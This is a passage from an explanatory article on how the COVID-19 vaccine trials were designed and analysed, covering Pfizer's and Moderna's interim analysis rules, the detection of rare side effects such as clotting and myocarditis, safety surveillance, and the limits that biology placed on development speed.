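Here t is the fraction of the planned cases that have occurred, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moderna planned to analyze its data after 53, 106 and 151 cases. The formula allows a total chance of error of about 0.02 percent by the first analysis, 0.75 percent by the second and the full 2.5 percent by the last, which fits the thresholds in Viele's comparison.

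| Trial | Planned volunteers | Cases at each look | Evidence needed for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 44,000 | 32, 62, 92, 120 and 164 | Probability above 99.5% that efficacy exceeds 30%; above 98.6% at the end |
| Moderna | 30,000 | 53, 106 and 151 | p below 0.0002, then 0.0073, then 0.0227 |
| AstraZeneca (US trial) | 30,000 | 75 and 150 | p below 0.00155, then 0.0245 |
| Janssen | 60,000 | Weekly, up to about 154 | A sequential probability ratio test |

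In this table, p is the chance that a vaccine only 30 percent effective would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. All four companies tested against 30 percent instead of zero, in line with the FDA's minimum, and each limited the total chance of a false success to 2.5 percent.

Janssen planned to check its data weekly, which is acceptable if the statistical test accounts for repeated looks. Its sequential probability ratio test was designed for continual checking and compares how likely the data would be with a good vaccine and with a poor one. Janssen could not start looking until half its volunteers had two months of follow-up and at least 20 had fallen ill, five of them severely.

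### Pfizer's rule, worked through

Pfizer used a Bayesian rule, which starts with a spread of probabilities over the possible values of efficacy and updates them as cases arrive. Pfizer's *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020) defines θ as the share of all cases that occur in the vaccine group. For two groups watched for equal time:

θ = (1 − efficacy) ÷ (2 − efficacy)

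For a useless vaccine, θ is one half, because the cases divide evenly between the two groups. At 30 percent efficacy, θ is 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or 0.412. The statisticians started from a Beta(0.7, 1) distribution, whose average is 0.412, so they began by assuming a rather poor vaccine. That assumption carried only about as much weight as 1.7 real cases. After n cases, of which v were in the vaccine group, the distribution becomes Beta(0.7 + v, 1 + n − v). Pfizer would declare success at an early look if the updated distribution gave more than a 99.5 percent probability that θ was below 0.412, and at the final analysis if that probability was above 98.6 percent.

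Requiring a high Bayesian probability doesn't by itself limit false positives when the data are analyzed several times. Pfizer's statisticians therefore also calculated how often vaccines of different efficacy would pass, and set the two thresholds so that a 30 percent effective vaccine rarely would.

| Total cases | Weakest result that succeeds (vaccine : placebo) | Efficacy at that split | Chance of succeeding at this look if true efficacy is 30% | If 60% | If 80% |
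|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 : 26 | 76.9% | 0.6% | 15.0% | 72.2% |
| 62 | 15 : 47 | 68.1% | 0.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| 92 | 25 : 67 | 62.7% | 0.2% | 17.5% | 3.7% |
| 120 | 35 : 85 | 58.8% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| 164 | 53 : 111 | 52.3% | 0.7% | 22.0% | Under 0.1% |
| Whole trial | | | 2.1% | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |

The protocol and the statistical plan agree on all of these splits. In both, 85 is the number of placebo cases at the 120-case analysis, which may be where Science got its mistaken figure of 85 vaccine cases at the final analysis.

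The plan also had boundaries for giving up. Pfizer would consider stopping if the chance of eventual success fell below 5 percent, for example if 15 of the first 32 cases were in the vaccine group. Neither kind of boundary was binding, so Pfizer could continue the trial even if the results crossed one.

According to the same calculations, a vaccine with a true efficacy of exactly 50 percent, the FDA's minimum estimate, had only a 44 percent chance of passing. Pfizer's design protected the public well against a poor vaccine but could easily reject a barely adequate one.

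### Were 32 cases too few?

Some outside experts objected that 32 cases were too few for Pfizer's first look, and the other companies planned to wait for more. Viele asked his audience which result was more convincing, 6 cases in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group, or 53 and 111. Both would just have met Pfizer's standard. The smaller count gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 43 to 92 percent efficacy, and the larger one about 33 to 66 percent. The early result is therefore better evidence that efficacy exceeds 30 percent, but it leaves much more uncertainty about how effective the vaccine is. Viele asked whether resolving that uncertainty could wait in a public health emergency.

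Pfizer's rule made it easier for the vaccine to succeed early. In an analysis at 32 of 164 cases, it allowed up to six cases in the vaccine group. Under Moderna's kind of error-spending curve, all 32 would have had to be in the placebo group. Both approaches keep the total chance of error within 2.5 percent, but Pfizer's used much more of that allowance at the start.

Stopping early also tends to exaggerate a vaccine's benefits, even with stricter boundaries. A vaccine can succeed at 32 cases only if it appears to be at least 77 percent effective. One that is really 60 percent effective has a 15 percent chance of doing so, and the company would then announce a figure at least 17 percentage points too high. The best protection is to keep counting cases after the first success, as Pfizer and Moderna both did.

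### The look that Pfizer dropped

In September 2020 Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, was still predicting a result by the end of October. His forecast relied on the interim analysis at 32 cases. Ugur Sahin, the head of BioNTech, told Science that the companies had planned that analysis when they expected infections to spread slowly. He saw no reason to wait months for another 30 cases if the vaccine already looked excellent at 32.

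The FDA wanted more data to support a request for emergency authorization and strongly recommended a later first look. In mid-October, when the trial still had fewer than 32 confirmed cases, the companies reconsidered. Infections among the volunteers were rising from one or two a day to ten or more. Going from 32 cases to 62 would now take about three days, instead of the two weeks to a month it would have taken at the old rate. Because waiting would give a more precise result with almost no delay, the companies asked the FDA to let them drop the first look.

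They also stored swabs from volunteers with symptoms instead of testing them. William Gruber, a Pfizer vice president, confirmed the pause to Langreth, Kresge and Griffin (2020), in *Pfizer and BioNTech take the lead*. If tests had confirmed a 32nd case before the FDA approved the change, the existing protocol would have required the companies to analyse the data and report to the FDA, and they might also have had to inform investors.

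The FDA approved the change on 3 November, the day of the presidential election. Testing resumed, and by 8 November the trial had 94 confirmed cases, enough for both the 62-case and the 92-case looks. That afternoon the data monitoring committee, made up of a statistician and four infectious-disease experts from outside the companies, reviewed the unblinded results and told Pfizer and BioNTech that the vaccine had easily met its goal.

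The companies announced only that efficacy was above 90 percent. With 94 cases, this means that at most eight were in the vaccine group. A Pfizer spokesperson told the trade reporter Castaneda that the nearest threshold was for 92 cases, which allowed up to 25 in that group. Viele said that a trial should have a written plan for overshooting its target. Pfizer's rule worked fairly well despite the overshoot, because the statisticians could calculate the Bayesian probability for any number of cases, and the revised plan called for interim analyses after "at least" 62, 92 and 120.

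Skipping an interim analysis cannot raise the chance of a false success if the thresholds for the other analyses stay the same. Pfizer kept them the same instead of using the error allowance this saved to loosen a later one.

### Did the companies delay the result for political reasons?

President Trump's charge that the result was delayed for political reasons is partly plausible. The trial may well have had 32 cases before 3 November without anyone knowing, because the swabs were in a freezer, untested. The vaccine proved so effective that it would almost certainly have passed an analysis at 32 cases. If the companies had kept to their original plan and continued testing, Americans might have heard the result before they voted.

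But the FDA had asked for the change, and there was a good scientific reason for it. The documents also fit the companies' account. Pfizer's revised statistical plan, dated 2 November, includes protocol changes made up to 29 October and does not change any threshold. Almost nobody at the company could see which volunteers had received the vaccine, so the people who proposed the delay did not know that they were delaying good news. However, Pfizer wrote in the plan only that it skipped the interim analysis "for operational reasons".

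Most of the evidence about motives comes from the companies, and their denials cannot settle the matter. Sahin also said that the FDA had never hinted at any concern about the election. The delay did not hold back the vaccine, because the FDA's two-month safety rule would have kept Pfizer from applying any earlier.

The untested swabs show a weakness of event-driven trials. The analysis waits for a set number of confirmed cases, so a company that controls the testing can delay it. In this trial the pause affected both groups alike and changed only the date of the result. But a company that knew how the cases were split between the groups could abuse that control, so it matters that the people who decide on the testing remain blinded.

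### The final counts

Pfizer reported its final analysis on 18 November, nine days after the first announcement. Of the 170 cases, 8 were in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 95 percent.

Moderna had a similar experience. It had planned its first look at 53 cases but had 95 by the time of the analysis in mid-November, 5 in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group. Two weeks later it had 196 cases, split 11 to 185, and an efficacy of 94.1 percent. That figure also came from an interim analysis, according to *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccine at completion of blinded phase* (El Sahly, Baden and Essink, 2021). Efficacy over the full blinded period, with about four times as many cases, was 93.2 percent, so the early figures were barely exaggerated.

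The early looks saved only a week or two, but they protected against the longer delay that a slower epidemic would have caused. If Pfizer's trial had continued to gain one or two cases a day, going from 62 cases to 164 would have taken between seven weeks and more than three months.

Pfizer had also fixed in advance what would count as a case. A volunteer needed at least one listed symptom and a positive test, and the illness had to begin at least seven days after the second dose. The start date made a large difference to the result. Between the first and second doses, 39 vaccinated volunteers and 82 on placebo fell ill, an efficacy of only 52 percent. Leaving those cases out of the main result made medical sense, because the immune system needs time to respond. But if Pfizer had chosen the start date after seeing the data, nobody could have known whether it had picked the one that made the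 vaccine look best.

Testing many outcomes creates the same danger as checking the data many times, since one outcome may succeed by luck. Pfizer planned to test its main outcomes in a fixed order. It would test efficacy in all volunteers only if the vaccine had first succeeded in those with no sign of an earlier infection, and would then test six further outcomes, including severe disease, one after another.

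### AstraZeneca's two sets of results

AstraZeneca also had a planned interim analysis, but its first results caused far more confusion. On 23 November 2020 it announced an average efficacy of 70 percent, based on 131 cases in British and Brazilian trials run by the University of Oxford. The average combined two very different results.

| Regimen | Vaccine cases | Control cases | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
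| Two full doses | 27 | 71 | 62% |
| Half dose, then full dose | 3 | 30 | 90% |
| Combined | 30 | 101 | 70% |

The half dose began as a measurement error. Two methods of measuring the strength of a batch from a new manufacturer gave different answers, and the researchers relied on the one that turned out to read too high. Some British volunteers therefore received about half the intended amount in their first injection. The researchers noticed when these volunteers had unusually mild side effects. With regulators' agreement, the researchers kept the volunteers in the trial and gave them a full second dose.

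The comparison between the regimens was not fair, because the researchers had not assigned volunteers to them at random. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, and many of its members had waited longer for their second injection. Later analysis of the full-dose volunteers found much higher efficacy when the gap between doses was at least twelve weeks than when it was under six. The longer gap is therefore a more likely explanation for the 90 percent figure than the smaller dose.

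AstraZeneca and Oxford had followed the statistical rules by specifying the combined analysis before seeing the results and adjusting it for the early look. The vaccine clearly prevented disease. But the rules limit only the chance of calling a useless vaccine effective, and the combined figure of 70 percent did not describe either regimen well. A doctor who wanted to know how well two full doses worked had to use the 62 percent figure, and a regulator still had little evidence about older people.

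The large American trial had one regimen and was supposed to settle the matter. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the trial had found an efficacy of 79 percent, based on 141 cases. Within a day the National Institutes of Health made public an unusual objection from the trial's data monitoring board, which had complained in a letter to the company and federal officials that AstraZeneca had published the most favourable data instead of the most complete. The figure used data only up to 17 February, and the board had seen newer results that put efficacy between 69 and 74 percent.

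AstraZeneca replied that it had set the 17 February cut-off for the interim analysis in advance. This was a fair answer to any suggestion that it had invented the figure or picked the date afterwards, but a poor reason to publish an efficacy of 79 percent without mentioning that later data looked worse. Three days after the first announcement, the company reported 76 percent from 190 cases.

The correction was small, and the vaccine was well above the FDA's minimum on either figure. The dispute was about what a company may tell the public between a planned analysis and a regulator's review, and a statistical plan does not cover that. Pfizer's first announcement gave neither a confidence interval nor the number of cases in the vaccine and placebo groups, and under its protocol the monitoring committee could only make recommendations, while the company decided. The FDA had said that it expected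 to hold an open meeting of its outside advisers, where they could examine the data, before authorizing a vaccine for emergency use. AstraZeneca had not yet reached that stage, so the monitoring board members were the only outsiders who could correct its figure.

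## Which harms could the trials not detect?

Pfizer gave its vaccine to about 21,700 volunteers before the FDA authorized it. The trial was large enough to measure efficacy but far too small to reliably detect a harm that affects one person in 100,000, which is roughly how rare the vaccines' most serious side effects turned out to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a harm affects each vaccinated person with probability p. The chance that it affects none of n people is (1 − p)^n. If a trial records no cases, the true rate could be zero, or it could be higher and the volunteers were lucky. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate for which that much luck would have only a 5 percent chance:

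(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is:

p = 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who reported no disasters in keyhole operations. In the series it examined, no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. Under the rule, the true risk could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

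For Pfizer's trial, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 21,720, or about 1 in 7,200. If 200 million people received the vaccine, a harm at that rate would affect about 28,000 of them, even though the trial recorded no cases.

The same formula gives the trial size needed to find a rare harm. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-100,000 event, a company has to vaccinate about 300,000 people, 14 times as many as Pfizer did. A single case could still be a coincidence. If the vaccine and placebo groups are equal in size and the placebo group has no cases, the vaccine group needs at least six for the difference to be statistically significant. To expect six cases at that rate, the company would need to vaccinate 600,000 people and give a placebo to 600,000 more.

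*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The limits are much weaker there because subgroups are smaller. Pfizer's trial in adolescents gave the vaccine to 1,131 people aged 12 to 15. A harm that affected none of them could still affect as many as 1 in 377 people of that age. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of AI systems.

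The FDA warned in June 2020 that the trials might be too small to detect infrequent reactions and might provide little safety information about groups such as pregnant women. It also noted that companies typically test a new vaccine on at least 3,000 people before licensing. With 3,000 people, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so Pfizer's trial could rule out harms about seven times rarer than a trial of that minimum size could.

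### The harms that appeared later

The table lists four examples, each a side effect or a group of side effects. Its last column gives the chance that a trial with 21,700 vaccinated people would include at least one case, if the reported rate is correct.

| Harm | Reported rate | Group most affected | Usual onset | From first public use to official action | Chance of one case in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
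| Anaphylaxis after Pfizer's vaccine | 11.1 per million doses | Women and people with a history of allergies | Minutes | 1 day | 21% |
| Clotting with low platelets after AstraZeneca's | About 15 per million first doses (UK) | Adults under 50 | 5 to 30 days | 9 weeks | 28% |
| Clotting with low platelets after Janssen's | 3.8 per million doses (US) | Women under 50 | 1 to 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 8% |
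| Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines | 10 to 20 per million people | Males under 30 | 2 to 3 days after the second dose | 6 months | 20% to 35% |

Anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction, was the first of these harms to be discovered. Two British health workers with a history of serious allergies reacted on 8 December 2020, the first day of the country's vaccination campaign, and the UK regulator issued a warning the next day. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted 21 cases in the first 1.9 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. It counted 10 in the first 4 million doses of Moderna's, a rate of 2.5 per million.

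Pfizer had excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines from its trial, so a case was even less likely to occur there than the table suggests. To manage the risk, vaccination sites kept adrenaline at hand and observed people for 15 minutes, or 30 if they had a history of severe allergy.

### Clots with too few platelets

The clotting disorder puzzled doctors because patients had dangerous clots but very few platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Many had clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain. Doctors call the condition vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis (VITT). According to *Vaccine-Associated Autoimmunity*, a review of such side effects, research groups in Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom described the first cases, often in young, previously healthy people.

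Of about 130,000 people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine in Norway, five health workers aged 32 to 54 fell ill within ten days. Denmark and Norway suspended the vaccine on 11 March 2021. On 7 April the European Medicines Agency listed their disorder as a very rare side effect, and British advisers recommended other vaccines for healthy people under 30. They raised the age to 40 a month later.

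Janssen's vaccine had been in use in the United States for only six weeks when the same disorder appeared. On 13 April the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause. They knew of six cases, all in women aged 18 to 48, among more than 6.8 million doses.

Six cases alone might not have justified stopping a national programme. Clots in the brain's veins normally affect something like 10 people per million each year, so two or three cases would occur by coincidence among 6.8 million people in any two weeks. These cases were different because the patients also had low platelet counts, a combination European doctors had just described. The pause also gave officials time to warn doctors against using heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it could make this disorder worse.

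The agencies lifted the pause ten days later, with a warning on the label. By then they had confirmed 15 cases, all in women. The rate was 7 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women. Further restrictions followed as evidence accumulated:

- In July 2021 the FDA added a warning about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after about 100 preliminary reports in 12.5 million doses.
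- In December 2021 the CDC recommended the mRNA vaccines over Janssen's. It had confirmed 54 clotting cases in the period up to the end of August.
- In May 2022 the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not have another one or would refuse it. The count had reached 60 cases, nine of them fatal.
- In June 2023 the FDA withdrew the authorization at the company's request.

Janssen's trial had included a case. In October 2020 the company paused the trial after a 25-year-old man in the vaccine group developed a clot and bleeding in the brain. Investigators found no clear cause, and the trial resumed that month. Later tests found antibodies typical of VITT. At the rate later reported in the United States, a trial of that size had only about an 8 percent chance of including a case. Even with this case, nobody could tell whether the vaccine was responsible, because there was only one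 patient and doctors had not yet described the disorder.

### Why the clots were so rare

*Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (Wang, Schönborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the clotting disorder to protein VII, which lies in the core of the adenovirus that both vaccines use as a carrier. A short stretch of this protein resembles part of platelet factor 4, a protein in human blood. Some people make antibodies against protein VII, often because of an earlier adenovirus infection. As their immune cells multiply after vaccination, a chance mutation can change one building block of the antibody so that it attaches to platelet factor 4 instead. The altered antibody then activates platelets and causes clots.

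To test this, the researchers gave the mutated antibody to mice engineered to have the relevant human proteins, and 13 of 15 developed clots. When they reversed the mutation, only 3 of 12 did.

The disorder also seems to require a particular inherited version of an antibody gene. Of 100 patients, 99 had this version, compared with 20 to 60 percent of the general population, depending on ethnicity. Even if a vaccine company had known this, it could not have used the gene to keep vulnerable people out of its trial, because the version is common and almost everyone who has it can receive the vaccine without harm.

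This explanation may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues could not rule out other contributing factors, and a September 2026 review, *Spike Protein at the Crossroads of Long-COVID and Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia*, still describes the trigger as incompletely understood. The review also found too little evidence to attribute the disorder to the spike protein, which all six of the programme's vaccines used. This is consistent with the cases, because the disorder followed the adenovirus vaccines and not the mRNA ones.

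Ordinary adenovirus infections can also cause VITT. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who developed clots about a week after a respiratory infection. His virus had a slightly different version of the same stretch of protein VII. Comparing the versions may help designers alter the protein to make a safer vaccine.

### Myocarditis in young men

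Israel vaccinated its young adults early and noticed cases of myocarditis, or inflammation of the heart muscle, in the first months of 2021. American reports followed in the spring, and the FDA added a warning to both mRNA vaccines on 25 June.

The risk of myocarditis after vaccination depended heavily on age and sex. In June 2021 the CDC put the rate at about 41 cases per million second doses in males aged 12 to 29, 4 in females of the same age and 2 in men of 30 and over. Most patients recovered quickly. *Considerations for mRNA Product Development, Regulation and Deployment Across the Lifecycle*, a 2025 review, gives an overall rate of 1 or 2 per 100,000 people and notes that a trial with 10,000 or 20,000 vaccinated people might include no cases. It adds that myocarditis is much more common after infection. But an average over all ages is a poor guide for young men, who have the highest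 risk from the vaccine.

In June 2025 the FDA required the labels of the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines to include new rates of myocarditis or pericarditis in the week after a dose of the 2023–2024 vaccines. The rates were about 8 cases per million doses for people aged 6 months to 64 years, and about 27 per million for males aged 12 to 24. These are lower than the rates from 2021, but they cover a different product, and many recipients had been vaccinated before. The FDA also added a follow-up study in which many patients' heart scans were still abnormal about five months later. Nobody yet knows whether this affects their long-term health.

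The cause of the myocarditis is much less clear than that of the clots. *Decrypting the Immune Symphony for RNA Vaccines* describes two leading ideas. The first is that antibodies against the spike protein also attack a similar protein in the heart. The second is that some people have an exaggerated inflammatory response to the mRNA or to the fat particle around it. *Myocarditis After mRNA Vaccination*, a 2026 review, develops the second idea and suggests that the fat particles reach the heart and damage its cells directly, but notes that other mechanisms may matter more in some patients.

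### Did speed cause the misses?

The programme's speed had almost no effect on whether the trials could detect these harms. Anaphylaxis starts within minutes, myocarditis within days and the clotting disorder usually within a month, so the two months of follow-up required by the FDA were long enough for all three to appear. If Pfizer had followed the same volunteers for five years before applying, it would have had the same 21 percent chance of seeing a case of anaphylaxis. Only more volunteers would have improved the odds, and the programme's trials were already unusually large. A traditional programme that took ten years and ended with a smaller trial would have been more likely to miss these harms.

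Speed may still have made one harm, myocarditis, more common. According to *COVID-19 and Myocarditis*, a higher dose of mRNA is associated with more myocarditis in the groups at risk. With another year, the company that skipped the search for the lowest effective dose might have found a smaller one that worked just as well. The gap of three or four weeks between injections may also have contributed. A short gap protected people sooner and let the trials finish earlier, but in February 2022 the CDC advised that eight weeks might be better for some people, especially males aged 12 to 39, partly because a longer gap might reduce the risk of myocarditis.

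The pace of vaccination also affected how many people were exposed before anyone noticed a problem. A safety signal appears only after a certain number of people have been vaccinated, so a slower campaign would have found the clotting disorder later. But patients also take time to fall ill and doctors take time to investigate, and a faster campaign vaccinates more people during that fixed delay. A slower campaign would have reduced this extra exposure, although it would also have left more people without protection from COVID-19.

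### What more time would have shown

Waning protection is different because it depends on time, and no increase in the number of volunteers could have revealed it in two months. Pfizer's later data showed a steady decline in efficacy:

| Time since second dose | Efficacy | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days to 2 months | 96.2% | 93.3% to 98.1% |
| 2 to 4 months | 90.1% | 86.6% to 92.9% |
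| More than 4 months | 83.7% | 74.7% to 89.9% |

A regulator who had waited for these results would have known in advance that protection against illness fades and that people might need boosters. The results would hardly have changed the decision to authorize, because even the last figure was far above the FDA's minimum. Protection against severe disease was also holding up well, with 30 of the 31 severe cases after the first dose occurring in the placebo group.

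The Delta and Omicron variants became widespread after the main trials had reported, so no amount of money would have let the companies measure protection against them in 2020. Pfizer's trial did include a small test of the Beta variant in South Africa. There were nine cases in the placebo group and none in the vaccine group, and the confidence interval for efficacy ran from 53.5 to 100 percent.

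The trials also left out some people who would later want the vaccine. Pfizer excluded people with weakened immune systems, and its first results did not cover pregnant women or young children. Further trials could have filled these gaps, but running the same trials for longer would not have.

### The loss of the placebo groups

Pfizer had planned to compare its vaccine and placebo groups for two years. But from December 2020, volunteers who became eligible for vaccination could ask which injection they had received, and those on placebo could get the vaccine. By mid-March 2021 most of the placebo group had done so. Only 8 percent of the vaccine group and 6 percent of the placebo group had completed six months of blinded follow-up after the second dose. The company's six-month efficacy figure of 91.3 percent is therefore based mostly on volunteers with less than six months of blinded follow-up.

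The main loss was evidence about common illnesses that a vaccine might make slightly more frequent. Suppose that 200 people in each group of 20,000 would normally develop some illness within two years, and that the vaccine raises this to 260. A trial with a placebo group would probably reveal the increase, but doctors in the community probably wouldn't notice it, because they see the illness all the time and have no reason to connect it with an injection many months earlier. Researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people instead, but these groups often differ in age, health and caution, which random assignment had balanced.

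The placebo groups were too small to reveal the rare harms, so losing them made those harms little harder to detect. The evidence collected before they were lost gave no cause for alarm. In the blinded part of Pfizer's trial, 15 people died in the vaccine group and 14 in the placebo group, and the investigators attributed none of the deaths to the vaccine.

Keeping people on placebo would have been hard to justify. By March 2021, 850 people in Pfizer's placebo group had developed COVID-19 in the main analysis, compared with 77 in the vaccine group. The companies could have compromised with a blinded crossover, in which volunteers return for a second course and receive whichever injection they did not have before, without learning the order. Everyone ends up vaccinated, and researchers can still compare people vaccinated early with people vaccinated late to see how quickly protection fades.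 Novavax did this in its American trial. The method requires more visits and injections, and researchers can't use it to compare vaccinated people with people who never had the vaccine, but it would have preserved some of what Pfizer and Moderna lost.

### How surveillance worked

After authorization, the United States relied on two main kinds of safety monitoring. The first was the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the FDA have run since 1990. Anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination, and the emergency authorizations required vaccination providers to report serious ones. VAERS covers the whole country, which makes it good at finding rare and distinctive conditions. It detected the first American clotting cases after Janssen's vaccine.

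But a report shows only that one event followed another. Doctors miss some cases, and publicity prompts reports of others that the vaccine did not cause. Regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, the reported clotting rate for AstraZeneca's vaccine in Britain was about 4 per million doses in early April 2021. It later rose to about 15 per million first doses, as doctors learned to recognise the disorder and younger people were vaccinated.

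The second kind uses linked health records. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the CDC works with health organisations that cover about 12 million people. The records show who received a vaccine and who later needed treatment, so researchers can calculate how often illnesses follow vaccination. For the COVID-19 vaccines, they compared illnesses in the first three weeks after an injection with illnesses in the following three weeks among other vaccinated people. Because they checked the data every week, they had to account for repeated looks, as the trials did. The system's weakness is that it covers a small share of the country, and few of the people in it had received Janssen's vaccine by April 2021.

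Detecting a harm took time because somebody had to receive the vaccine, fall ill and get a diagnosis, and a doctor had to suspect a connection and report it. Officials then had to check the medical records and work out how many cases to expect by chance. Myocarditis took longest to detect, largely because the United States vaccinated older people first. Most young men became eligible only in the spring of 2021, so there were few cases to find before then.

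The FDA had expected that companies might vaccinate many people quickly, and advised them to plan their monitoring before licensing. It suggested registers to follow women vaccinated during pregnancy, and bar codes on the containers so that health records would show which vaccine each person had received. In October 2020, it also asked its outside advisers what active follow-up an emergency authorization would require.

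This monitoring was part of the evidence for safety, because the trials could not rule out risks below about 1 in 7,000. The agencies used it to set observation times after injections, change the gap between doses and steer people away from Janssen's vaccine. Without it, the FDA would have had only the trial results when it reviewed that vaccine in 2022, and those results had been good enough to authorize it.

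## Which steps could money not shorten?

Money cannot make a volunteer's immune system respond faster, and it only indirectly affects how soon people in a trial catch the disease. Even when these waits are fairly short, they limit how much faster the whole project can go.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967, for machines that split a task among many processors. Suppose extra resources make a share f of the work go s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

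1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]

If money can speed up 80 percent of the work in a ten-year project, making that part ten times faster cuts it from eight years to about ten months. The other two years remain, so the project takes 2.8 years, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if the eight years shrank to nothing, the project would still take two years, so no budget could make it more than five times faster.

Research doesn't follow the formula exactly. Researchers can sometimes redesign a study so that spending more shortens a step that used to take a fixed time, for example by enrolling more volunteers. Two fixed steps may also run side by side, so that only the longer one adds to the total. The formula also leaves out failure. Parallel work can save more time than the formula predicts if the alternative is to start again after a candidate fails, but rushing a step saves no time if researchers have to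 repeat it.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff need training from the people who already know the work, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. Doubling a team from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs of people from 45 to 190. This rule of thumb, known as Brooks's law, matters less when people can work separately. Pfizer's large trial used 152 sites, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*, and each could enrol volunteers under the same protocol without much help from the others. Work in a vaccine factory is harder to divide this way, as Emergent found with its inexperienced temporary staff.

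### Pfizer's eleven months

Pfizer and BioNTech took 335 days to go from the published sequence to an authorized vaccine. The table divides that time into three kinds. Removable waiting is time when a project stands still until somebody makes a decision or holds a meeting. Compressible work goes faster with more people or equipment. Fixed time depends on biology, or on a rule about how long to observe people.

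| Period, 2020 | Days | What happened | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January to 29 April | 109 | BioNTech designed and tested four candidates and made doses for the first trials | Compressible work |
| 29 April to 27 July | 89 | The companies compared candidates and doses in small groups | At least 28 days fixed; the rest compressible work, with the usual waiting between phases mostly removed |
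| 27 July to 24 August | 28 | The first volunteers in the large trial received two doses 21 days apart, then waited 7 days for immunity to build | Fixed time |
| 24 August to 8 November | 76 | Enrolment continued while infections accumulated | Wait for infections, which a larger trial can shorten |
| 8 to 20 November | 12 | The median volunteer reached two months of follow-up | Fixed time |
| 20 November to 11 December | 21 | The FDA reviewed the application and consulted its outside advisers | Compressible work and some removable waiting |

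The large trial shows why the companies had to allow time for the immune response. For about ten days after the first injection, the vaccine and placebo groups had the same number of cases, according to *COVID-19: vaccine's progress*.

From 27 July, Pfizer's trial waited for infections and collected safety follow-up at the same time. It had enough cases by 8 November, but Pfizer could not apply until about 20 November because it still needed more follow-up. To meet the FDA's two-month rule by then, the median volunteer must have had a first injection around the end of August. If Pfizer had enrolled everyone on the first day, it could have applied in mid-October. Enrolment accounted for about five weeks of the delay, which more sites and staff could have shortened. The other 82 days were the gap between doses and the two months of follow-up.

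Together with the 28 fixed days in the early trials, that makes 110 days, about a third of the total. By Amdahl's law, no amount of money could have made Pfizer's path more than three times faster. Even if everything else had gone ten times faster, the vaccine would still have taken more than four months. This estimate is rough, because the early laboratory work probably included some fixed time too, and the two-month rule was a judgement that another regulator might have made differently.

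### Waiting for infections

A simple formula gives the time a trial needs to collect its cases:

waiting time = cases needed ÷ (participants × infection rate)

The infection rate here is the average across the vaccine and placebo groups, and it includes only illnesses that meet the trial's definition of a case. Under the assumptions in Pfizer's protocol, it was 0.91 percent a year, so 164 cases would occur among 35,200 usable volunteers in about six months.

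Pfizer originally planned to enrol 30,000 people and later raised the number to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. The table applies the protocol's assumptions to trials of different sizes and to a slower and a faster epidemic. It assumes every volunteer is already past the second dose at the start.

| Volunteers enrolled | Infection rate | Wait for 164 cases |
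|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | As assumed | 9.0 months |
| 44,000 | As assumed | 6.1 months |
| 88,000 | As assumed | 3.1 months |
| 44,000 | Half as high | 12.3 months |
| 44,000 | 3.5 times as high, as Viele estimated for autumn 2020 | 1.8 months |

Doubling the number of volunteers in a trial halves the wait for results only if the extra volunteers join early enough. Pfizer enrolled its last volunteers on 14 November, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*, six days after the monitoring committee had seen the first results. Nobody who joined after 11 October could have contributed a case to those results, because cases counted only from 28 days after the first injection.

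When infections are falling, a trial may never collect enough cases to finish. Suppose a trial needs 164 cases and collects 60 in its first month, and infections then halve every month. It will collect 30 in the second month and 15 in the third, and its total will never exceed 120. A trial with twice as many volunteers would collect 120 cases in the first month and reach 164 before the end of the second.

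In the spring and summer of 2020, when lockdowns seemed to be working, there was a real worry that too few trial participants would catch the virus to show whether the vaccines worked. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* reports that researchers were expanding their trials into countries with more infections. Pfizer's trial eventually covered six countries. By the autumn the problem had disappeared. The United States had failed to control the epidemic, and the rapid spread of the virus helped the trials to finish.

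### Infecting volunteers deliberately

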